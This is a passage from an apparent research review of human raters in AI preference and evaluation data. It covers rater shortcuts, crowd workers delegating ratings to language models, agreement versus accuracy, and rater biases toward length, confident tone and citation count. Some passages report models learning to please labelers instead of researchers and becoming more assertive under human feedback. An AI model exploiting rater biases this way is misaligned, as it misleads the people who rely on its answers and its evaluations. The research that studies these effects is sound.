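Much less is known about the raters who produce labels for commercial models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes them as paid annotators in managed production systems, often crowd workers or contractors. It hypothesizes that stressful conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction, so that adding more labels would not cancel the effect, but it does not measure this. It also notes that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from safety labeling and content moderation, and that the available datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks and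 time on task. Many include timestamps, from which outsiders can roughly estimate how long a label took, but not how much of that time the rater spent reading.

### Handing the reading to a language model

A rater can also avoid reading by giving the text to a language model. The best evidence that crowd workers do this comes from writing tasks. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 in June 2023 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. The researchers trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and checked its results against records of typing and pasting. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries.

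The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used a model. In a larger sample of 720, the estimate was 28% among people who faced no restrictions and 16% among those the researchers directly asked not to use a model and blocked from copying and pasting. Asking people afterward was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught by near-certain signs, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, admitted using a model.

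More recent figures vary widely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a five-minute survey in which the researchers' checks flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk workers had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The tasks and detection methods differ too much to establish a trend, but the choice of platform clearly matters.

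None of these researchers measured how often raters ask a model which of two answers is better. Raters probably do this more often when sources are long, because asking could save hours with a 50-page source but less than a minute with short answers. This is an inference from raters' incentives.

A rater's use of a language model would also be hard to detect. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) notes that existing detectors mostly look for statistical differences in writing style, and a choice between A and B contains no writing to analyze. The paper proposes having models answer the same questions, then testing whether workers' answers agree with each other more than the models' answers would explain. People who really did the task should share some information that the models lack.

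Delegating to a model doesn't necessarily make a label less accurate. In the Prolific study, the summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. A model that processes the whole source might well catch an error that a hurried rater would miss. But delegation does make raters' labels less independent. If three raters use the same model, their votes may amount to one opinion, and the developer will mistake the model's preferences for human ones.

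*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on subjective labeling with 410 annotators. Those who saw a model's suggested labels often accepted them. They felt more confident than annotators without suggestions, but were no faster.

### Which shortcuts are documented for long sources

Researchers have evidence of five shortcuts, though often from tasks other than rating.

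| Shortcut | Evidence from short texts | Evidence from long sources |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Yes, in rating | Yes, in answering questions |
| Confirming a first choice | Probably, in rating | None |
| Keyword search | None in these recordings | Yes, in rating |
| Sampling a few claims | Yes, on instruction | Yes, on instruction |
| Delegation to an AI | Yes, in writing | None |

The evidence for stopping early with long sources comes from the *LongBench v2* experts, who usually answered well before their time ran out. Keyword search is the only shortcut here that people have been found using unprompted while rating against long documents, in Krishna and colleagues' study of long summaries.

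Raters who confirm their first choice could misjudge answers more often with a long source than they do in PreferRead. A rater who already favors one answer might search the source only for passages that support it, and a longer source is more likely to contain a passage that seems to support it. This is speculation, since nobody has recorded raters searching a long source this way.

When raters check only a sample of an answer's claims, they are often following instructions. To test their trained models, Chang and colleagues asked workers to pick one checkable fact from each answer and look it up online. Hwang and colleagues had experts check only a few central claims per report. If a report makes 40 claims and one is wrong, a rater who checks eight at random has a 20% chance of finding the error. Choosing the central claims improves the odds of catching a serious mistake, but only if the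 rater can tell which claims are central without having read the sources.

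## Repeated ratings of long-document summaries

Researchers rarely record how raters read. More often, they give the same summary to several raters and measure how well the judgments match. High agreement means that raters are consistent, but this could be because they all read the source or because they all took the same shortcut.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of summaries. In each pair, one summary is faithful and the other contains an error, and the flawed one looks better in 60 pairs. Raters who never open the source, and who share the same idea of what looks good, will agree on all 100 pairs but be right on only 40. Raters who read carefully, but each make independent mistakes on 20 pairs, will be right on 80, though any two will agree on only about 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

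Low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement because it puts an upper limit on the raters' accuracy. When two raters disagree about a question with a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so two raters who disagree on 32% of such questions can't have an average accuracy above 84%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both raters can give the same wrong answer.

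Agreement about the ranking of systems has the same weakness. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) reports alpha for single summaries and split-half reliability for rankings. Split-half reliability is the correlation between the results from two independent groups of ratings, and two groups with the same bias will produce the same ranking.

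### OpenAI's ratings of short posts

OpenAI's early work on summarization is a useful starting point because the researchers rated some of the same items as the raters they hired. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a reward model. Raters had little to read, since the example posts in the paper run to about 250 words and the summaries were under 48 tokens.

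In an earlier project, researchers found that their labelers judged quality differently than they did, so the model learned to write summaries that the labelers liked but the researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points). If every comparison had a right answer, the researchers' average accuracy was at most about 87%.

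Many comparisons probably had no right answer. In one post, a woman worries that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. The first summary mentions her trouble with the bridal party, but also includes doubts about trying on dresses that she never quite expresses. The second mentions only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The instructions gave most weight to capturing the essence of the post, then to clarity, then to accuracy, so the four may have followed them correctly.

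The 77% agreement also partly reflects the labelers' training. Labelers who learn to predict the researchers' choices will agree with them more often, whether or not the researchers are right. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined the goal as summaries that were good by their own judgment.

The labelers' ratings of news summaries are better evidence that they read the source. They preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, which the researchers at first suspected was a mistake. The researchers looked at the 20 cases, out of 143, where this preference was strongest. Thirteen of those summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The labelers' explanations made sense, and nobody could have noticed the unsupported details without checking the article.

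### Judging a book in pieces

A year later, some of the same researchers tried to collect ratings for whole books. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues broke the job into pieces small enough for a rater to read:

1. Software cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens (450 words).
2. A model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens, using its summaries of earlier passages as context.
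3. Software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The model keeps summarizing groups of summaries until there is one for the whole book, usually after four rounds in total.

Raters could work at any level, either writing a summary or choosing between two by the model. They judged each summary against the text it summarized, which was a passage of the book in the first round and a set of shorter summaries after that. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and each comparison of two summaries took another 1.5. Reading a full book took over 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took at least another hour. Together, these took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

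To test the finished system, Wu and colleagues paid labelers to read whole books. They chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models could not have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7, which comes to roughly 960 hours of reading. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries were better, similar to the agreement on short Reddit posts. A long source apparently doesn't have to lower agreement if raters have read it. However, the models differed greatly in size and training, so many of these comparisons may have been easy.

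The finished summaries scored well below any of the smaller tasks, partly because errors build up from one round to the next. Suppose each of the four rounds distorts 5% of the details it passes on. Raters who compare each summary with its direct input will find 95% of the details accurate every time, but only 81% of the details in the final summary will match the book (0.95⁴). A rater in a later round can also reward an error, because a statement that repeats a mistake in the input looks accurate.

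Some errors also can't be detected from a passage alone. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model, which had only the passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A rater with the same passage could easily have accepted that. Wu and colleagues also describe themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the final summary, and raters who check the summaries at each stage have no reason to object. Labelers who read all of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* noticed that one summary never mentioned his presidency.

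Raters also agreed less often when they found the summaries they were working from less coherent. Letting them consult the book when something was confusing might have caught some errors. Wu and colleagues considered this but decided against it, partly because it would have made the raters' task harder.

### Rating one claim at a time

Another way to shrink the task is to divide the summary and leave the source whole. Krishna and colleagues tested this on 120 summaries of SQuALITY stories and PubMed articles, which run to several thousand words. They split each summary's sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which gave short claims, often single clauses. Three raters marked every claim as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), and the summary's score was the average:

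$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} F_c$$

Here *n* is the number of claims and *F_c* is the mark for claim *c*. Suppose a summary of the shipbuilding audit makes ten claims, and three raters accept nine, eight and nine of them. Their scores are 90, 80 and 90 out of 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 4.7 points. Krishna and colleagues calculated this spread for each summary, then calculated it for ratings of whole summaries.

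| Summaries | Average spread, whole summary | Average spread, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying from the source restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The large drop for SQuALITY probably overstates the benefit. Its whole-summary scores came from an earlier project with different raters, who used a 100-point scale. The improvement was smaller for PubMed, where Krishna and colleagues collected both sets of ratings themselves. The claim-level raters also saw automatically highlighted passages, which may have directed them to the same evidence.

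Averaging could also reduce the spread without improving anyone's judgment. If most claims are faithful, nearly every score falls between 80 and 100, and raters will look close together even if they disagree about which claims are wrong. Krishna and colleagues' estimates of the correlation between human and automatic scores partly address this concern. For PubMed, the margin of uncertainty was 0.15 with claim-level ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Compressing scores into a narrower range doesn't change a correlation, so the claim-level scores seem to have distinguished better between summaries. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, although there were only three systems for each collection.

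Judging every claim is slow, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated the scores that would have resulted if each rater had judged a random half of the claims. These scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. Ignoring ties, the two sets put 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries in the same order. Some of that agreement is automatic because the full scores include the sampled half. The spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. For PubMed, rating 30% of the claims or fewer gave a wider spread than rating the whole summary at once.

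Sampling works less well when errors are rare. If a summary has one wrong claim, a rater who judges half the claims has only an even chance of seeing it. Krishna and colleagues expected this problem but thought it unimportant for the systems of the time, which made plenty of errors, though it matters more for better systems. Sampling also saves less time than it seems to, because nearly all the raters Krishna and colleagues questioned said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

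A more basic objection is that the formula counts all claims equally. A summary of the audit that wrongly attributes the overrun to steel prices but gets everything else right scores 90, the same as one whose only error is the month the audit was published. Adding ten trivial but true claims to the first summary would raise its score to 95 without correcting the error. A summary that makes one safe claim and leaves out everything important scores 100.

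Weighting claims by importance would solve part of this. Scores for a medical summary, for example, could give more weight to claims about the patients, their treatment and their outcomes. Krishna and colleagues mention this possibility but point out that importance depends on the field and the reader, so a standard set of weights would be hard to agree on. Raters who scored whole summaries had to judge importance for themselves, and some of their disagreement may have come from judging it differently.

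### Raters who had already read the book

Kim and colleagues also had raters judge summaries claim by claim. The raters had already read the novels for pleasure. GPT-4 split the five AI summaries of each book into claims, 3,158 across all the books. The raters marked each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave reasons, and quoted the book where they could. They could search the book's text but did not have to reread it.

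| Model | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% |

The comparison between these models is fairly sound because the same person rated all five summaries of a book, though the models are long out of date. No more than five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout. Raters reported omissions in their general comments, and these reports don't closely follow the faithfulness scores. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims, yet raters criticized its summaries for omissions less often than GPT-4 Turbo's.

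Finding a second reader of the same new novel is difficult, so Kim and colleagues could measure agreement on only two books. On 115 claims, the two raters agreed 91.3% of the time. Because most claims were faithful, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.62 implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 77% of the claims. The raters therefore achieved a little under two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance, a weaker result than the raw agreement of 91.3% suggests.

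The researchers also looked for claims with the same meaning in the first and last summaries that a rater judged. They found 46 in five books, and the raters gave all 46 the same label both times. So the raters were not guessing, but their labels could still be wrong, because a rater who has misremembered a plot will make the same mistake twice.

The raters found broad claims hardest to document. One rater knew at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a quotation as proof. Another said that 20 or 30 quotations would have fitted one general claim. Claims about emotions and claims that were only partly true caused similar trouble. For 107 claims, raters could find no evidence either way.

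Of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed, 39% misdescribed a character's situation or a relationship, and 32% misdescribed events. The quotations raters supplied were often too short for someone who hadn't read the book to judge the claims. At least for novels, then, a developer can't fully check raters' work from the evidence they give unless someone else reads the book.

### Errors that agreement hides

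Short sources make it practical to test whether raters who agree are also right. For *STORYSUMM* (2024), Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues collected 96 AI summaries of stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words, or about three minutes of reading, and the summaries averaged 139 words.

In a first trial, four people from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, labeled each summary faithful or unfaithful. A summary passed if at least three of the four people in a group labeled it faithful. The pass rate was 97% with the Mechanical Turk workers, 64% with the freelancers, and 45% when the researchers did the task themselves. Workers who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree, so the Mechanical Turk workers would have looked excellent if judged by raw agreement.

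The researchers then compared three more careful methods. In the first, three freelancers judged each summary sentence by sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Their kappa was 0.85, high enough that most researchers would consider the labels reliable. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and resolved every disagreement through discussion. Before the discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. In the third, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three new freelancers decided whether the suggestions were right.

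Subbiah and colleagues removed the third method's false alarms and then combined the results. This lowered the share of summaries judged faithful from 63.5%, based on the sentence-by-sentence labels, to 37.5%. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Found by this method alone | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 | – |
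| Discussion among researchers | 43 | 4 | – |
| Suggestions from GPT-4 | 50 | 6 | 15 |

The freelancers with near-perfect agreement missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her. The summary attributed both actions to one man, and only the raters with GPT-4's suggestions caught the error. Errors that every method found tended to concern main events, while errors that some methods missed often involved small details or distortions of meaning that readers easily overlook.

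Subbiah and colleagues did not count false alarms for the first two methods because they accepted every error found by either one. Some of the 60 are therefore debatable. For example, one summary says a dog is named Tomorrow. The dog believes this, but readers can infer that it isn't the dog's name.

All three methods may also have missed some errors. Capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of the total. Of the freelancers and the researchers, one group found 35 unfaithful summaries and the other found 43, with 24 found by both. If the two groups had found errors independently, the total would be about 35 × 43 / 24, or 63, close to the 60 on the combined list. But both groups found the obvious errors most easily, so their findings were not independent, and the true total is probably higher.

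Errors also seem to become harder to spot as models improve. The sentence-by-sentence raters found 15 unfaithful summaries by older models and 20 by newer ones. One of the three raters had missed the error in 6 of the older models' summaries and 15 of the newer models'. These numbers are small and come from different stories.

An older comparison of crowd workers and experts supports the doubts about agreement. In *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had both groups score 1,600 summaries of short news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more (alpha 0.49) than the experts did in their first round (0.41), yet the two groups' scores were almost unrelated. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a later analysis of the same ratings, found that agreement between experts and crowd workers was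 no higher than 0.25 on any quality.

Some of the crowd workers' mistakes had nothing to do with reading the article. One summary contained the words "caught on camera camera camera". Experts gave it 1.7 for fluency, while crowd workers gave it 2.8, not much below the 3.4 they gave a cleanly written summary of the same story. A summary of a soccer story ended by telling readers to click for more news. Experts gave it 2.3 for relevance, while crowd workers gave it 4.4. Fabbri and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they may not be typical.

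The experts agreed much more about consistency than about relevance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares each expert with the median of the other two and reports an average alpha of 0.75 for consistency and 0.42 for relevance. Experts can check consistency against the article, but relevance depends partly on what the reader wants to know. Asking about consistency separately would therefore make it easier to tell a mistake from a difference in taste.

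### How researchers report ratings now

Researchers often publish too little for readers to judge how good their ratings are. In Krishna and colleagues' survey of papers from 2018 to 2022, 33 had several people rate each long summary, but only 12 of those reported how well the raters agreed. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate free-form text by AI systems. Their review covers dialogue and stories as well as summaries, and the sources were not necessarily long.

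Mei and colleagues checked each paper for 20 details, such as the number of raters, their instructions and their pay. They thought most studies should report 15 or 16 of these, but the median paper reported 7. About half the papers included the instructions, 29% mentioned payment, and 9% gave statistical measures such as confidence levels. No paper used a power analysis, which estimates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference. Papers got credit for any mention of a detail, so these figures overstate how thorough the reporting was.

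Among papers that stated the number of raters, the median was three. Of those with more than one rater, 51% reported how well the raters agreed, a higher share than in the earlier survey, though the two surveys cover different kinds of paper. Mei and colleagues don't accept agreement alone as proof of quality, partly because low agreement can come from real differences of opinion or from unclear instructions. Only 22% of papers described any procedure for ensuring good ratings, such as training or a pilot study.

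Researchers now also use human ratings as the standard for testing AI judges. At EMNLP, a large annual conference, the share of papers that used both people and AI judges to assess the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues found no clear improvement in reporting among the papers that used human ratings this way. If raters in such a study went by appearance, an AI judge that did the same would score high for accuracy.

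Researchers rarely check one another's evaluations by repeating them. In *ReproHum #0729-04*, Junker (2025) repeated part of a 2022 test of MemSum, a system that summarizes long documents by selecting sentences from them. For each of 63 PubMed articles, the original raters ranked MemSum's summary against one from an older system, NeuSum, with 1 as the better rank. MemSum's average rank was 1.38 and NeuSum's was 1.57. Junker gave the same summaries to four students, who slightly preferred NeuSum (1.46 to MemSum's 1.49). The students' agreement with one another was only a little better than chance (kappa 0.17).

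The original result was weak. Three of the 63 pairs contained identical summaries, and MemSum won 36 of the other 60. A 95% interval around that 60% win rate runs from about 48% to 72%, so it includes an even split. With only one rating per pair in the published data, nobody could measure agreement between raters. Junker's students chose MemSum in 116 of 240 judgments, or 48%.

The students would probably have struggled to agree however carefully they read. In more than half the pairs, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences. The students also had no medical training, and unlike the original raters, they couldn't skip a pair when they had no preference.

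In both studies, raters compared the summaries with the article's abstract instead of the full article, which in this collection is about 15 times as long. This kept the reading load small, but it tested how well each summary matched the abstract. A summary could lose points for including an important finding that was missing from the abstract.

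## Effects of length, tone and citation count on raters' choices

High agreement between raters can come from a shared taste for answers that look good. Researchers measure such tastes by changing an answer's surface features and seeing whether its ratings change, or by searching thousands of existing votes for features that winning answers share. A randomized experiment can show that a change in the text caused a change in ratings, but only for that change and the raters recruited. Vote analyses cover far more questions and raters, but longer answers may win because they are better, and more votes don't rule that out.

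### Padding a text with empty words

The cleanest experiment used peer reviews instead of AI answers. Like a grounded answer, a peer review makes claims about a source, and nobody can judge those claims properly without knowing the source. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues took one review of each of ten papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They lengthened the reviews by hand, from an average of 268 words to 755, without adding anything useful. They turned section headings into opening sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the multiple-choice answers in prose, and pasted in the paper's abstract.

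The researchers then recruited 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference or supervised their reviewing. Each person received one paper with either the original or the padded version of its review, chosen at random. On a seven-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. In random pairings of one evaluator of each version, the padded version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 60% to 69%). This corresponds to a Bradley–Terry lead of about 0.58 points for the padded version.

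The evaluators also scored four qualities on five-point scales. Padding a review raised its score for covering all the required aspects by 0.83, for constructiveness by 0.37, for supporting its judgments by 0.31 and for understanding the paper by 0.25. The higher coverage score is partly excusable, since a review with more text under every heading looks more complete. The higher support score is harder to excuse, because the padding contained no new evidence and the evaluators had the paper in front of them.

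No evaluator saw the two versions side by side. A rater comparing them directly might have noticed the repetition and marked the longer one down, so the effect could be smaller for preference labels. The padding also nearly tripled the length, a bigger difference than most pairs of AI answers would have. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study, though the researchers hadn't told them it concerned length.

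### Confident and cautious answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers written by language models. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications and answered how-to questions. The researchers instructed them to sound cautious and unsure, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers on Prolific, who couldn't see these instructions, checked 1,500 answers for errors. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

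The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing an error, excluding refusals. An inconsistent answer misrepresents something in the request, such as the article it was meant to summarize, so this category is close to unfaithfulness.

| Instruction to the model | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistent: crowd | Inconsistent: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
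| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowd raters reported factual errors a little over half as often as the researchers did when answers were cautious, but less than a tenth as often when answers were confident. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd raters reported.

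The researchers' percentages rest on small numbers, consistent with factual errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 confident ones, so the difference could be chance. The crowd checked several times as many answers, so its drop from 7.1% to 2.2% is less likely to be chance. Even if confident and cautious answers were equally accurate, the crowd would have missed more of the errors in the confident ones. A more serious weakness is that the researchers were testing their own hypothesis and served as their own experts.

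Tone was also harder to isolate than length because the hidden instruction changed the content of the answer as well as its tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe under the confident instruction. Under the cautious one, its answer contained a disclaimer about limited knowledge of sloe gin and directions for making ordinary gin. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

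The workers had little time to check facts. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a worker had to read the request and both answers, look for seven kinds of error in each, and check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

Another part of the study suggests how tone might affect error reports. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different request. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factually accurate and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the request. The researchers suspect that workers first form an overall impression, which then influences each specific judgment. If so, asking about accuracy separately won't fully remove the influence of that impression.

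A different group of workers gave overall scores from 1 to 5 using their own standards. Refusals lowered these scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. Scores from workers who had just checked the same answers for errors were more closely related to the errors, so a developer can make errors count for more by asking raters about them first.

Assertiveness scores and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than another model whose answers received similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that training with human feedback increases assertiveness, because the two models differed in many other ways.

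### Adding length to the vote formula

Vote analyses start from the Bradley–Terry formula and add a term for each feature of interest. The method used here comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. With length as the only added feature, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B+\gamma z))}$$

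Here *r* is a model's score as before, *z* measures how much longer answer A is than answer B, and γ (gamma) is the weight that best fits the votes. If γ is zero, length doesn't help predict which answer won once the models' scores are known.

The meaning of γ depends on how researchers scale *z*. LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length, so a 40-word answer against a 20-word one counts as a large difference (0.33), and 520 words against 500 as a tiny one (0.02). It then normalized the result, which usually means dividing by the standard deviation. If LMSYS did that, γ is the effect of a typical difference in length between two answers in the collection being studied.

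When two models are evenly matched, *r* cancels out and γ alone determines the win rate. LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length, so a typical length advantage raised the win rate from 50% to 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)) ≈ 56%. The weights for headings, lists and bold type were all about 0.03 or less. These effects are small for a single vote but can change a ranking. When LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

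Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer depends on why the longer answers won. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning question step by step. This makes the answer longer and also more likely to be correct, so adjusting for length would take away credit the model had earned. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) later added emoji count and emotional tone to the formula in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and similarly warned that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

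### Citations that do not support the claim

Votes on answers with citations resemble ratings of grounded answers more closely. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a section to Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, and collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks. Voters asked their own questions, from factual lookups to market analysis, and saw two answers with links to web pages.

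The researchers used normalized differences between the two answers, following LMSYS. The weight for length was 0.334, enough to raise the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 58%. The weight for the number of citations was 0.209, enough to raise the chance to 55% for the answer with more citations. To test whether the content of the cited pages mattered, the researchers had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and judge whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

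Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which correspond to win rates of 57.2% and 56.7%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. To recognize many of the irrelevant citations, a voter would have had to open the cited page and read it. Some led to pages on a related subject, while others were attached to claims that differed subtly from what the page said.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but their estimates leave this uncertain. With 800 votes, the 95% interval around a weight of 0.27 would span at least about 0.13 to 0.41. Each weight also reflects a typical difference between answers in the number of that kind of citation, rather than a single citation. If answers differed by four supporting citations on average but only two irrelevant ones, equal weights would mean that each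 irrelevant citation had twice the effect of a supporting one.

Length is a bigger problem, because an answer with more claims has more citations of every kind, and the description of this analysis doesn't mention a separate term for length. Part of the 0.27 could therefore reflect voters' usual preference for longer answers. The result does show that voters didn't penalize irrelevant citations enough to offset whatever advantage came with them.

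The votes themselves have some value. Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some disagreement is inevitable because only the voter knows exactly what they wanted from the answer.

### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from people better able to judge the citations. The first 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. These researchers asked questions about the scientific literature. For each question, software retrieved 30 passages or abstracts from papers, and two models wrote cited answers from the same material. *SciArena* also removed bold type, bullet points and other formatting from the answers.

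Zhao and colleagues' results differed from those of Search Arena in almost every respect. Length had a weight of 0.141, or a win rate of 53.5%, and citation count had a weight of just 0.039, or 51%. In a sample of 3,000 votes, supporting citations had a weight of 0.155. Irrelevant and contradicting citations, counted together, had a weight of −0.154, so an answer with more of them won about 46% of otherwise even matches.

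The reversal for bad citations is too large to be chance. The raters' expertise is a plausible explanation, because the answers name papers by author and year, and someone who works in the field may know what a cited paper found without opening it. The votes were also fairly consistent. A second expert agreed with 82% of a sample of votes, and researchers who rejudged a pair at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time.

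It is less clear whether the researchers reached their judgments by reading the sources. The 30 retrieved passages are up to 480 tokens each and could take about 45 minutes to read in total, while the full papers would take many hours. The researchers cast an average of about 200 votes each. They may have relied mostly on what they already knew, which would help them less with an unfamiliar document.

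Zhao and colleagues also interpret the smaller weight for length as a sign of less length bias. Formatting probably explains little of the difference from other sites, since adding it to the Chatbot Arena analysis lowered the weight for length only from 0.267 to 0.249. Scaling could explain more, because the weight measures the effect of a typical difference in length. Models that write from the same 30 passages may produce answers of similar length, so a typical difference would be fewer words. The weight would then be smaller even if researchers valued each extra word as much as the public does.

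### The same votes with more controls

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They also analyzed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions, in which 31 annotators with PhD-level training judged the answers. They put every feature in the same formula, divided each difference by its standard deviation, and reported by how many percentage points an increase of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning.

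| Feature | SciArena | 95% interval | ResearchQA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | 0.1 to 3.5 | +11.7 | 5.3 to 18.0 |
| Citation count | −3.5 | −5.3 to −1.8 | −6.5 | −12.9 to −0.1 |
| Length | −1.2 | −3.4 to 1.0 | +21.4 | 13.9 to 29.0 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | 1.0 to 7.4 | −0.2 | −8.7 to 8.2 |

In both collections, then, experts preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues had found a slight preference for more citations in much the same votes. The two results are compatible because of how Hou and colleagues measured diversity. They used Shannon entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources:

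$$D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of different sources and *p_i* is the share of citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers twice each. When two answers are equally diverse, the one with more citations usually cites the same sources more often. The negative weight for citation count therefore reflects raters' dislike of repeated citations more than a dislike of sources. Zhao and colleagues had no separate measure of diversity, so the benefit of new sources and the penalty for repetition would have partly canceled out in their weight of 0.039.

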